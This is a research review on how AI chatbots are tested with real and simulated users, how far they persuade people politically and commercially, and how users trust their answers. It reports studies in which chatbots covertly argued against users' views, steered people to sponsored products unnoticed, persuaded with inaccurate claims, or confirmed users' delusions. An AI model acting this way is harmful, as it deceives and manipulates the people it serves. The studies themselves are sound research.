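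*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones. The researchers sampled 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI assistants, and gave each user's goal to 24 simulators. A language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, and software grouped similar descriptions. A realistic simulator's conversations would fall into the same groups as the real ones, in about the same proportions.

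None of the simulators closely matched real users. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, two sets of real users with similar coding goals differed by 0.028, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best simulators, differed from real users by 0.246. It rarely reproduced the terse commands that people type, and it was too friendly and too grateful. A simple classifier could tell real from simulated users more than 90% of the time, whichever model played the user. The simulators were given goals taken from real conversations, and could well have differed even more if they had also had to decide what to ask about.

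*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how such differences affect test results on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI customer-service agent handles requests such as changing a flight while following company rules. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 paid participants play the customer instead, on 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators talking to the same agent.

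The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with human customers and on up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers made the tasks easier by giving all the details at the start and responding politely to the agent's mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, for example, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages.

Testing with simulated patients who behaved like this would probably have missed the main problem in the medical-advice trial, because they would have told the chatbot everything at once. Hua and colleagues tried to avoid this in some of their tests by having a simulated patient give short replies and answer only what the chatbot asked.

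Simulated users can also make a product look worse than it does with real users. The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people, probably because those models had trouble following the task instructions. Describing a simulator's faults to it doesn't reliably make it more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

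Results can also depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the same agent succeeded on 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and on 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Evaluators could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer on 18 tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent always failed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%, and with American participants it was 45.2%. Although these averages were close, the success rates at individual levels differed by about 15 percentage points on average. With people, the agent succeeded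 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. Five failures in a row on a task probably reflect some bad luck, so results would tend to improve on another try even with the same simulated customer. Selection explains the gap on the medium tasks less convincingly.

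The simulated customers also represented some groups worse than others. The average mismatch between simulation and people was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested only with simulated customers could have missed that its product worked less well for some users.

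The results for reliance are even less encouraging. In an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I., people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The answers covered five subjects and used confident, moderate or hesitant wording. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave language models the same choices and compared their decisions with people's across all 15 combinations of subject and wording.

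The best model's reliance rates were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. A larger model, Qwen 72B, put the combinations in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.87) but was off by 30.9 points. The best model's estimates of how much the subject mattered were off by 8.3 points on average, while assuming it made no difference would have been off by only 4.6. These were older open models, and newer ones may do better, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models aren't reliably more realistic as users.

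### When simulation worked

The most favourable evidence comes from *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five AI interviewers (chatbots that interview people for research) on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and AI use at work. Each interviewer spoke to 30 people on each topic (450 in all), and also to 30 simulated participants.

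Ivey and colleagues based the simulated participants on research into how people behave in interviews. Each one had 200 memories and a low, medium or high level of traits such as talkativeness and willingness to share private information. It could draw on only a few memories at a time and sometimes failed to recall the right one, so an interviewer had to work to get answers. This design removes much of the excessive helpfulness that Zhou and colleagues saw.

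Across 12 measures, such as how many of the planned topics an interview covered, the simulated and human results correlated at 0.86 on average. The average was still 0.83 when a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, played the participants. For both simulated and human participants, the most common cause of a bad experience was an interviewer that kept repeating its questions.

The correlations were lowest for participants' comfort (0.60) and overall experience (0.67), and the simulation underestimated both. The transcripts suggest one reason for the mismatch on comfort. People who felt uncomfortable often said nothing to the interviewer and complained in a survey afterwards, while simulated participants tended to object out loud, which prompted the interviewer to move on. The simulation could therefore make an interviewer look more considerate than it was. This matters for safety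 testing because testers would want to find discomfort that users don't voice.

The 0.86 also calls for caution, because each correlation rests on only 15 pairs of results and can be high even when the simulated level is far off. Ivey and colleagues also set the mix of traits using surveys of the human participants, which a team testing a product before release might not have. Even so, the study is a good model for others because it checked the simulation against people separately for each outcome. Expert judges had rated the simulated participants as realistic as the human ones, so their ratings alone wouldn't have revealed the problem with comfort.

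### People with problems of their own

Participants who bring their own problem know details that a scenario card leaves out, and they care about the answer. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a test with such participants, offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an assistant designed to help people prepare for a medical appointment. People who used the assistants were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians who reviewed the conversations found those with the assistants more comprehensive.

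Studying real patients is more realistic, but researchers don't know the correct answers in advance. Bean and colleagues could count mistakes because they knew which condition each scenario described. Without that knowledge, researchers need clinicians to judge the conversations, or they have to wait for the outcomes. The participants in the Google study filled in their survey right after the chat, so it can't show whether the appointment went any better. People who agree to try a health chatbot may also differ from those who decline.

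*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment that followed patients for longer. For a month in 2025, some patients of 117 physicians got access to a medical chatbot and others didn't, with about 5,800 completed visits in each group. Another 62 physicians had no patients with access, which provides a useful second comparison because seeing many patients with chatbot advice might change how a physician treats all patients, including those without it. The researchers tracked outcomes in medical records for months after the experiment ended, so they didn't have to rely on what patients remembered or chose to report.

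### Choosing a stand-in

The right stand-in depends on what could affect the result. A vignette is enough to find out whether people understand a warning label or object to a piece of advice. If the result depends on what users type, as it did in the medical-advice trial, researchers need participants who write their own messages, or a simulator that has been checked against such people. If it depends on what users want or fear, role-players are a weak substitute for people who have the problem.

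Simulated users can help a company rank versions of a chatbot and decide which to study further, provided that someone has checked the simulator on a similar task and outcome. But the studies by Zhou, Seshadri and Wang and their colleagues give little reason to trust simulated success or reliance rates as forecasts for real people.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the ranking holds. It helps to include a version that did badly in simulation, because a company that tests only the two best versions on people won't find out whether those people would have preferred the one that came last.

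## Persuasion in assigned conversations and in ordinary use

Chatbots reliably change people's political views in laboratory studies. How much they do so in deployment depends largely on whether people have these conversations at all.

### Assigned conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to persuade them of one of 707 political stances. The conversations moved participants toward the assigned stance by an average of roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

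Participants had to start the conversation, but they could leave after two turns and receive the same fee. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, so most of the conversation was voluntary.

The researchers also gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies, and supplying information worked best. The more factual claims a model made in a conversation, the more people's views shifted. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

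In a companion paper in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that promoted one side or the other in an election, then measured changes in their opinions and voting intentions (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). They ran the experiment before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the chatbots moved ratings of the candidates by about 10 points in Canada and Poland, but only about two to four points in the United States. A smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics found shifts of about 10 to 14 points. One likely reason is that Americans had already heard much more about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris than about psychedelics policy. The effect measured on an obscure issue may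 therefore be a poor guide to the effect on a presidential race, even in another laboratory experiment.

All these experiments also include only people who agreed to take part in a study. Someone who would close the window as soon as a chatbot mentioned an election is unlikely to be among them. If such people are also harder to persuade, the average effect measured in the experiments would be higher than the effect on the electorate, even if every voter had the conversation.

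### AI against debaters and canvassers

A 10-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing how large a shift a skilled person could produce in the same chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with several kinds of human persuader. In three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy stances by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

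The human persuaders had a strong incentive, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them.

| Persuader | Shift in views compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
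| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching didn't significantly improve debaters' results, though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written at any point in their past conversations.

Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

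The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across the different kinds of persuader, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing errors, since their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

Reply length matters for deployment because a paid participant in a 14-minute conversation may read several 300-word replies about a policy, while someone who asked a chatbot a passing question may skim the first one. Some of the AI's lead over people could therefore disappear in ordinary use. But the AI still did as well as coached champions when it was restricted to short, slow messages, so long replies explain its lead but not its whole effect.

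Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that held such conversations in January could expect to lose most of the benefit by a November election.

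### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Kalla ran the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether these effects appear in ordinary use. The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

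The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

That conclusion is plausible, but the two kinds of persuasion differed in more than their setting, including in how often the chatbot got a chance to argue. The covert group's average effect, 0.034 standard deviations, includes anyone who never mentioned the policy. If everybody raised it, that was also the effect among those who did. But if only a tenth of the group raised it, and nobody else's view changed, the effect among those people would have been 0.34 standard deviations, almost the same as for the open conversation.

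The same result could therefore come from a persuasive chatbot that rarely had a chance to persuade users, or from an unpersuasive one that often did. The distinction hardly matters for a forecast about the same policy and similar users, because the population effect is small either way. It matters a lot for a forecast about a subject that users raise every day, or about the week before an election, when many more people may ask about politics.

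The chatbots also differed in whether they disclosed their intent to persuade. People might be more guarded when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them, which would give covert persuasion an advantage. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent made a chatbot less persuasive. The researchers tested disclosure on issues where AI had been especially persuasive in earlier work, so that there would be an effect to reduce. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, found no detectable loss of persuasiveness when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and belief still fell by about 9 points.

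Neither result suggests that openness makes a chatbot more persuasive, so openness alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold advantage for the open conversation. The amount of arguing it allowed is probably more important. A chatbot that argues openly can spend a whole conversation on the policy and present dozens of claims, while one helping somebody with a household budget can add perhaps a sentence or two about economic policy before the user notices something odd.

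Timing also favoured the open conversation, which came at the end of the eight weeks, while the effects of some covert arguments could have had weeks to fade. But timing can't account for the whole difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded that much, it would still be 0.14 standard deviations, four times the covert effect.

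The covert effect is also small enough to be hard to measure. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error would be between 0.05 and 0.09 standard deviations, depending on how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones. The true effect could be zero or about three times the estimate. Even at three times the estimate, it would be only about a third as large as the effect of the open conversation.

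The result is good evidence that a chatbot with a hidden position on one economic policy won't change many people's minds about that policy in two months. It doesn't rule out larger effects on subjects that people discuss more often or know less about, or among people who ask a chatbot directly how they should vote.

### How many people would have the conversation

Unlike a company that already has users, a political campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how hard that is.

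In an initial survey experiment, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In a second experiment, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were also about as persuasive as a chatbot.

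Chen and colleagues then advertised on Meta's platforms for people to talk with the chatbot, and offered $1 to anyone who did. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. Most of the people who dropped out therefore did so before writing a message.

The calculation for a national campaign follows the prediction chain. About 130 million people is roughly half of American adults.

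130 million people reached × 73/8,253 × 5% = about 57,000 votes

About 1.1 million people would have the conversation. The average effect across everyone who saw the advertisement is 0.04 percentage points. The 5% figure comes from the follow-up survey, so it already accounts for five weeks of fading.

Even the estimate of 57,000 is probably too high for this method. A university ran the advertisement, and people respond more readily to universities than to many other organisations. The estimate also assumes that people who arrive from an advertisement are as easy to persuade as survey participants, but Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that the survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage.

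### The discount for real life

Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost per vote of changing voters' minds at $48 to $74 with a chatbot, depending on how they recruited people, and $100 with a video advertisement. The comparison relies heavily on one assumption.

Forced exposure probably inflates the video's effect, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain if the video ran as a YouTube ad that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole survey effect would remain.

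Their figures make it possible to calculate the costs under other assumptions.

| Share of the survey effect that remains | Video, cost per vote | Chatbot, cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |

The published comparison takes the video's cost from the bottom row and the chatbot's from the top row. When both costs come from the same row, the video is about 50 to 75 times cheaper. Even if the chatbot keeps its full effect, it is cheaper than the video only if the video keeps less than about 2% of its effect.

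This choice is defensible because Chen and colleagues were setting bounds, and even under assumptions this generous, the chatbot was not a way to reach a large share of voters. They also list the assumption among the study's limitations. The comparison of $48 with $100 is not a best estimate.

The share of its survey effect that the chatbot would keep in ordinary use is unknown. It may well be larger than the share video kept, because a person who has typed two messages is paying at least some attention, while a video can play with no one watching. But if the chatbot also kept only 14%, the 57,000 votes would fall to about 8,000.

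The 2025 experiments used models that companies have since replaced. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. These results are a reason to raise estimates of how much chatbots persuade the people who talk to them, but the share of people willing to talk still limits the overall effect. At the response rate of the Meta advertisement, a chatbot that persuaded everyone it talked to would persuade only 1% of the people who saw the invitation.

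### Campaign texts and calls

Campaigns can avoid part of this problem by contacting voters first. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters before the 2026 midterm elections. One was the West Virginia congressional campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat who described himself as "personally pretty against AI". These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about and, in some cases, to try to change voters' minds.

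Voters can receive a text without clicking on an advertisement, but they still have to reply. The useful figure for a forecast is therefore the share of recipients who reply more than once, not the number of conversations. If a campaign reports 10,000 conversations and the lasting effect is 5 points, it gains 500 votes whether it sent 100,000 texts or two million. But a campaign that sent 100,000 could expect many more votes from texting the rest of the state, while one that sent two million may already have texted nearly everyone.

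A campaign's persuasive effect also depends on who replies. If supporters answer its texts more often than opponents do, many of its conversations will be with people who already agree with it. An average effect from a study that deliberately included opponents would then be the wrong figure for predicting the campaign's results.

American rules also forbid political calls with an AI voice to mobile phones unless the owner has agreed to receive them, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). The conservative group Club for Growth asked the Federal Communications Commission in August 2026 to waive this requirement, but a spokesperson told Reuters that the commission had "zero plans" to act on the request.

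Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*, describes a *PNAS* experiment in which about 4,300 American adults debated politics with AI callers. Male-sounding and female-sounding voices were about equally persuasive. A campaign could use that result to choose a voice, but comparing two voices doesn't measure how many voters would hang up regardless of the voice.

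Unwanted contact may also do harm that a measure of attitude change misses. For example, a campaign could change a voter's mind about tuition fees but annoy them enough to lose their vote. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion requires participants to see the messages and doesn't ask whether people regard the outreach as legitimate. Their experiment in the United States and the UK found penalties both for trying to persuade people and for using AI to do it.

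People who covertly use AI to persuade others don't have to ask them for a conversation. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines a discontinued Reddit experiment in which AI agents didn't ask for one.

### Changing minds and changing behaviour

Chen and colleagues count each person who comes to agree with a policy as a vote, but agreeing with a policy in a survey is much easier than acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both attitudes and actions. They recruited 14,779 adults in the UK and had AI models ask them to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

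To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second.

The conversations that changed attitudes the most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The first experiment tested five models in three kinds of conversation. Across these 15 conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

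These correlations are too uncertain to show that no relationship exists. A true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce a result like this by chance with 15 conditions, and even a true correlation of 0.7 is possible with eight. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, which left little variation for attitudes to predict.

The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a strategy that let the model combine several techniques. How much people said they had learned predicted changes in attitude very well in both experiments, but didn't predict signing.

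Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilising people are different processes. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A supporter can sign without any change in attitude, so a study that measured only attitudes would miss much of the effect on supporters.

Laboratory results on attitudes may therefore predict the direction of an effect on actions, but not how the conditions rank. All eight strategies increased signing, but a safety team that restricted only the strategy that changed attitudes most would have restricted the one that increased signing least.

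Information may influence donations more readily, provided that it is the right kind. In the fourth experiment of their study with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to Save the Children. An AI that explained what a donation would achieve raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations with the AI and the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

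Fading matters less, though, for actions that people take during the conversation. A petition signature or a donation still counts even if the person has forgotten the chatbot by the next morning. At the response rate of Chen and colleagues' advertisement, reaching 130 million people would lead to 1.1 million conversations. An effect of 19.7 points would then produce about 225,000 signatures, four times the estimated number of votes.

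That figure combines American exposure with a British effect, and it doesn't account for differences between an advertisement's audience and paid participants. It also isn't a forecast of turnout, because voting takes more effort than filling in a form and happens on a fixed day. The petition experiments have a real outcome, but they are still laboratory studies.

### Two readings of the gap

One reading of this evidence is that laboratory studies overstate the danger of mass persuasion. As Tadepalli puts it, "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly argues that most people will go on consuming little political news however much of it AI produces, and that AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to change how people relate to politics.

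The evidence supports this reading well for campaigns that have to recruit their audience. Fewer than one in a hundred people who saw an advertisement offering money had even a short conversation. Better models make little difference to that share, and the effects of the conversations mostly fade within months.

The other reading is that laboratory studies focus on the wrong kind of influence. They usually measure whether opponents change their attitudes, which leaves out supporters who only need a push to act. Most also use a chatbot that starts an argument, but an assistant that people already ask for recommendations may be a more likely source of influence.

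*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or an AI assistant. A fifth of the books were sponsored, which participants didn't know. When the assistant tried to persuade people to take sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, and few noticed that it was steering them.

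Participants needed the assistant to find a book, so they were exposed to its persuasion. But this was still a laboratory study with an assigned task, and most people care less about which free book they get than about economic policy. The shopping assistant also only had to influence a choice people hadn't yet made, which is probably much easier than arguing against a view they already held, as Kalla's chatbot had to. Some political decisions are like the book choice in this way, such as a vote for a minor local office or on a ballot measure the voter has never heard of.

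There is little field evidence for this second reading. Kalla's experiment is the nearest political test, and it found little effect. Its covert chatbot shifted answers to a yes-or-no question by 1 percentage point, but that is an average over everyone assigned to use it, so it isn't directly comparable with a laboratory effect of 10 or 20 points. A better comparison is the effect of Chen and colleagues' advertisement, which works out to 0.04 points per person reached.

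If the 1-point effect is not due to chance, a chatbot with ten million similar users would change about 100,000 users' answers. That is more than the advertisement would change by reaching 130 million people, and the chatbot wouldn't have to invite anyone to talk about politics. A forecast for a campaign's chatbot should therefore start with its response rate. A forecast for an assistant that people already use should start with how often they ask it about the subject and how often they notice when its answers are slanted.

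## Trust ratings and actual reliance

Whether users notice a slanted or mistaken answer depends partly on how much they trust the chatbot, but researchers use "trust" to mean three different things. Some mean the rating people give a chatbot on a questionnaire, some mean how often people follow its advice during a task, and others mean a habit of using it without checking its answers.

How much people say they trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. A nurse might rate an assistant highly but rarely open it, while a student might call a chatbot unreliable but paste its answers into an essay every week.

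Questionnaire results also depend on the question. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated advisers whose help had been mixed. AI advisers averaged 5.3 for persuasiveness and human advisers 4.4, but the averages for reliability were closer, at 4.0 and 3.8.

### Calibrated reliance

Following a chatbot's advice is good or bad depending on whether the advice is right, which gives four possible outcomes.

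| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Good reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person doesn't follow it | Under-reliance | Good rejection |

Reliance is calibrated when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Counting how often they follow advice doesn't measure this. Suppose a chatbot gives right answers to 80 of 100 questions and wrong answers to the other 20. Ana follows 60 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Ben follows 72 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones. Both follow 75 answers, so a log of how many answers each person followed would show no difference between them. But Ana follows three quarters of the answers whether they are right or wrong.

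If Ana and Ben each get 60% right on the 25 questions where they reject the chatbot's answer, Ana ends up with 75 right answers out of 100 and Ben with 87. Accepting every chatbot answer would have produced 80, so Ana's caution lowered her score.

A useful cue can help people match their reliance on an AI to its accuracy. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants could switch from their own prediction to an AI's. When they saw the AI's confidence, they relied on it more if the figure was above 80% and seemed to rely on it less if it was below 60%. Without the figure, they relied on the AI about equally at every level of confidence. Showing confidence helps only if the AI is right more often when its confidence is high.

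### Ratings of right and wrong answers

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested similar cues for chatbots with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person read a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong. One recommended watering the plant daily, and another gave a starting dose five times too high.

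People rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, at an average of 3.78 out of 5 compared with 3.63. Some screenshots also included a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers varied separately from whether the answer was right. High confidence raised accuracy ratings by about 0.15 points compared with low confidence, as much as being right did.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Among people who had seen a sign of confidence, trust rose by about half a point if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong. The small differences between kinds of indicator, such as confidence labels and source icons, disappeared.

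This is weak evidence against the indicators, because people who already know that an answer is wrong learn nothing more from a label. Outside a study, there is usually nobody to tell people that an answer is wrong, so the ratings from before the announcement are a better guide to ordinary use. But the participants were judging an answer to somebody else's question, and the study didn't measure whether they would have acted on it.

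McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, is a Penn State article about an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar of the same university. In the experiment, 477 people each sent a health question to a chatbot and got false information back, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. They found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

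Some participants also had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to check did so. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and a small warning icon didn't lower it. People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful. Because every answer was false, any loss of trust counted as an improvement, and the experiment can't show whether the button would also make people doubt correct answers.

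Users of a real product also give high ratings to conversations that may mislead them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. In some conversations, for instance, Claude confirmed a user's belief that colleagues or government agents were spying on them. In others, it wrote every message the user sent to a romantic interest.

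Severe disempowerment potential was rare. Its most common form, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice, or adopted its judgments, in ways that went against their own values. This finding is partly circular, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify these cases. But conversations in which users had come to believe something false got above-average ratings. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users have noticed, but a thumbs-up isn't evidence that no harm occurred.

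In both the laboratory and the field, people often rate misleading answers favorably. The sizes of the effects can't be compared, because one study used a five-point scale and the other counted thumbs ratings. The experiments also can't show how often the problem arises in practice, because the researchers decided how many participants would get a false answer.

### Trust without a change in behaviour

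High trust doesn't necessarily lead people to act differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated ChatGPT much more trustworthy than human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. But they promised a malaria charity an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

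One explanation is that ChatGPT and the human advisers recommended almost the same thing. When they suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' £35.90. ChatGPT also supported what the participant already had in mind in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People can rate advice highly without changing their plans if it confirms what they already intended to do.

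When the researchers asked the same model how to divide the £97 without a participant involved, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. Anyone who tested the model only this way would have expected much more generous advice than participants received.

ChatGPT may still have affected donations. Given the spread of the answers, it could have lowered them by as much as £10 compared with no advice, or raised them by about £1.

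### Caseworkers with a chatbot of varying quality

Researchers need questions with known answers to see whether people follow the right advice. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits such as SNAP, the American food-aid programme. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP's complicated rules.

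A control group of 31 caseworkers worked without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

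Caseworkers relied on the chatbot both too much and too little. On easy questions, which most of them could answer unaided, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. On hard questions, caseworkers who received only correct suggestions scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group, but they could have scored 100% by accepting every suggestion. Participants in the medical-advice trial also sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis.

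Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau". It means a better chatbot may hardly improve people's decisions. Raising the chatbot's accuracy from the middle band to the top raised the caseworkers' scores by only 3 percentage points.

Inattention may explain some of the under-reliance, since 37% of participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers also have many demands on their attention at work. The results were similar without them.

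The average gain across all the chatbots was 21 percentage points, but this isn't a forecast for a real product, because more than half of the caseworkers with a chatbot saw one that was at least 96% accurate. A chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles would have scored between 76% and 82% on these tests. The table suggests that a chatbot of that quality would produce a gain of between 8 and 24 points, if caseworkers used it at work the way they used the chatbots in the test.

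### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, is a good field comparison. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Penda introduced AI Consult, an assistant that uses a language model to comment on a clinician's notes during a patient's visit.

Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, examined records of 258,106 visits over eight months in 2024. In the first version of the AI assistant they studied, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Clinicians rated 31% of the assistant's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. Yet they used it in only 21.7% of visits, although the share rose from 4% to 47% over the period.

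The ratings came only from people who had chosen to ask the assistant. In interviews, clinicians said they used it for difficult cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. The ratings therefore leave out cases where a clinician is confident and wrong, where unrequested advice could help most.

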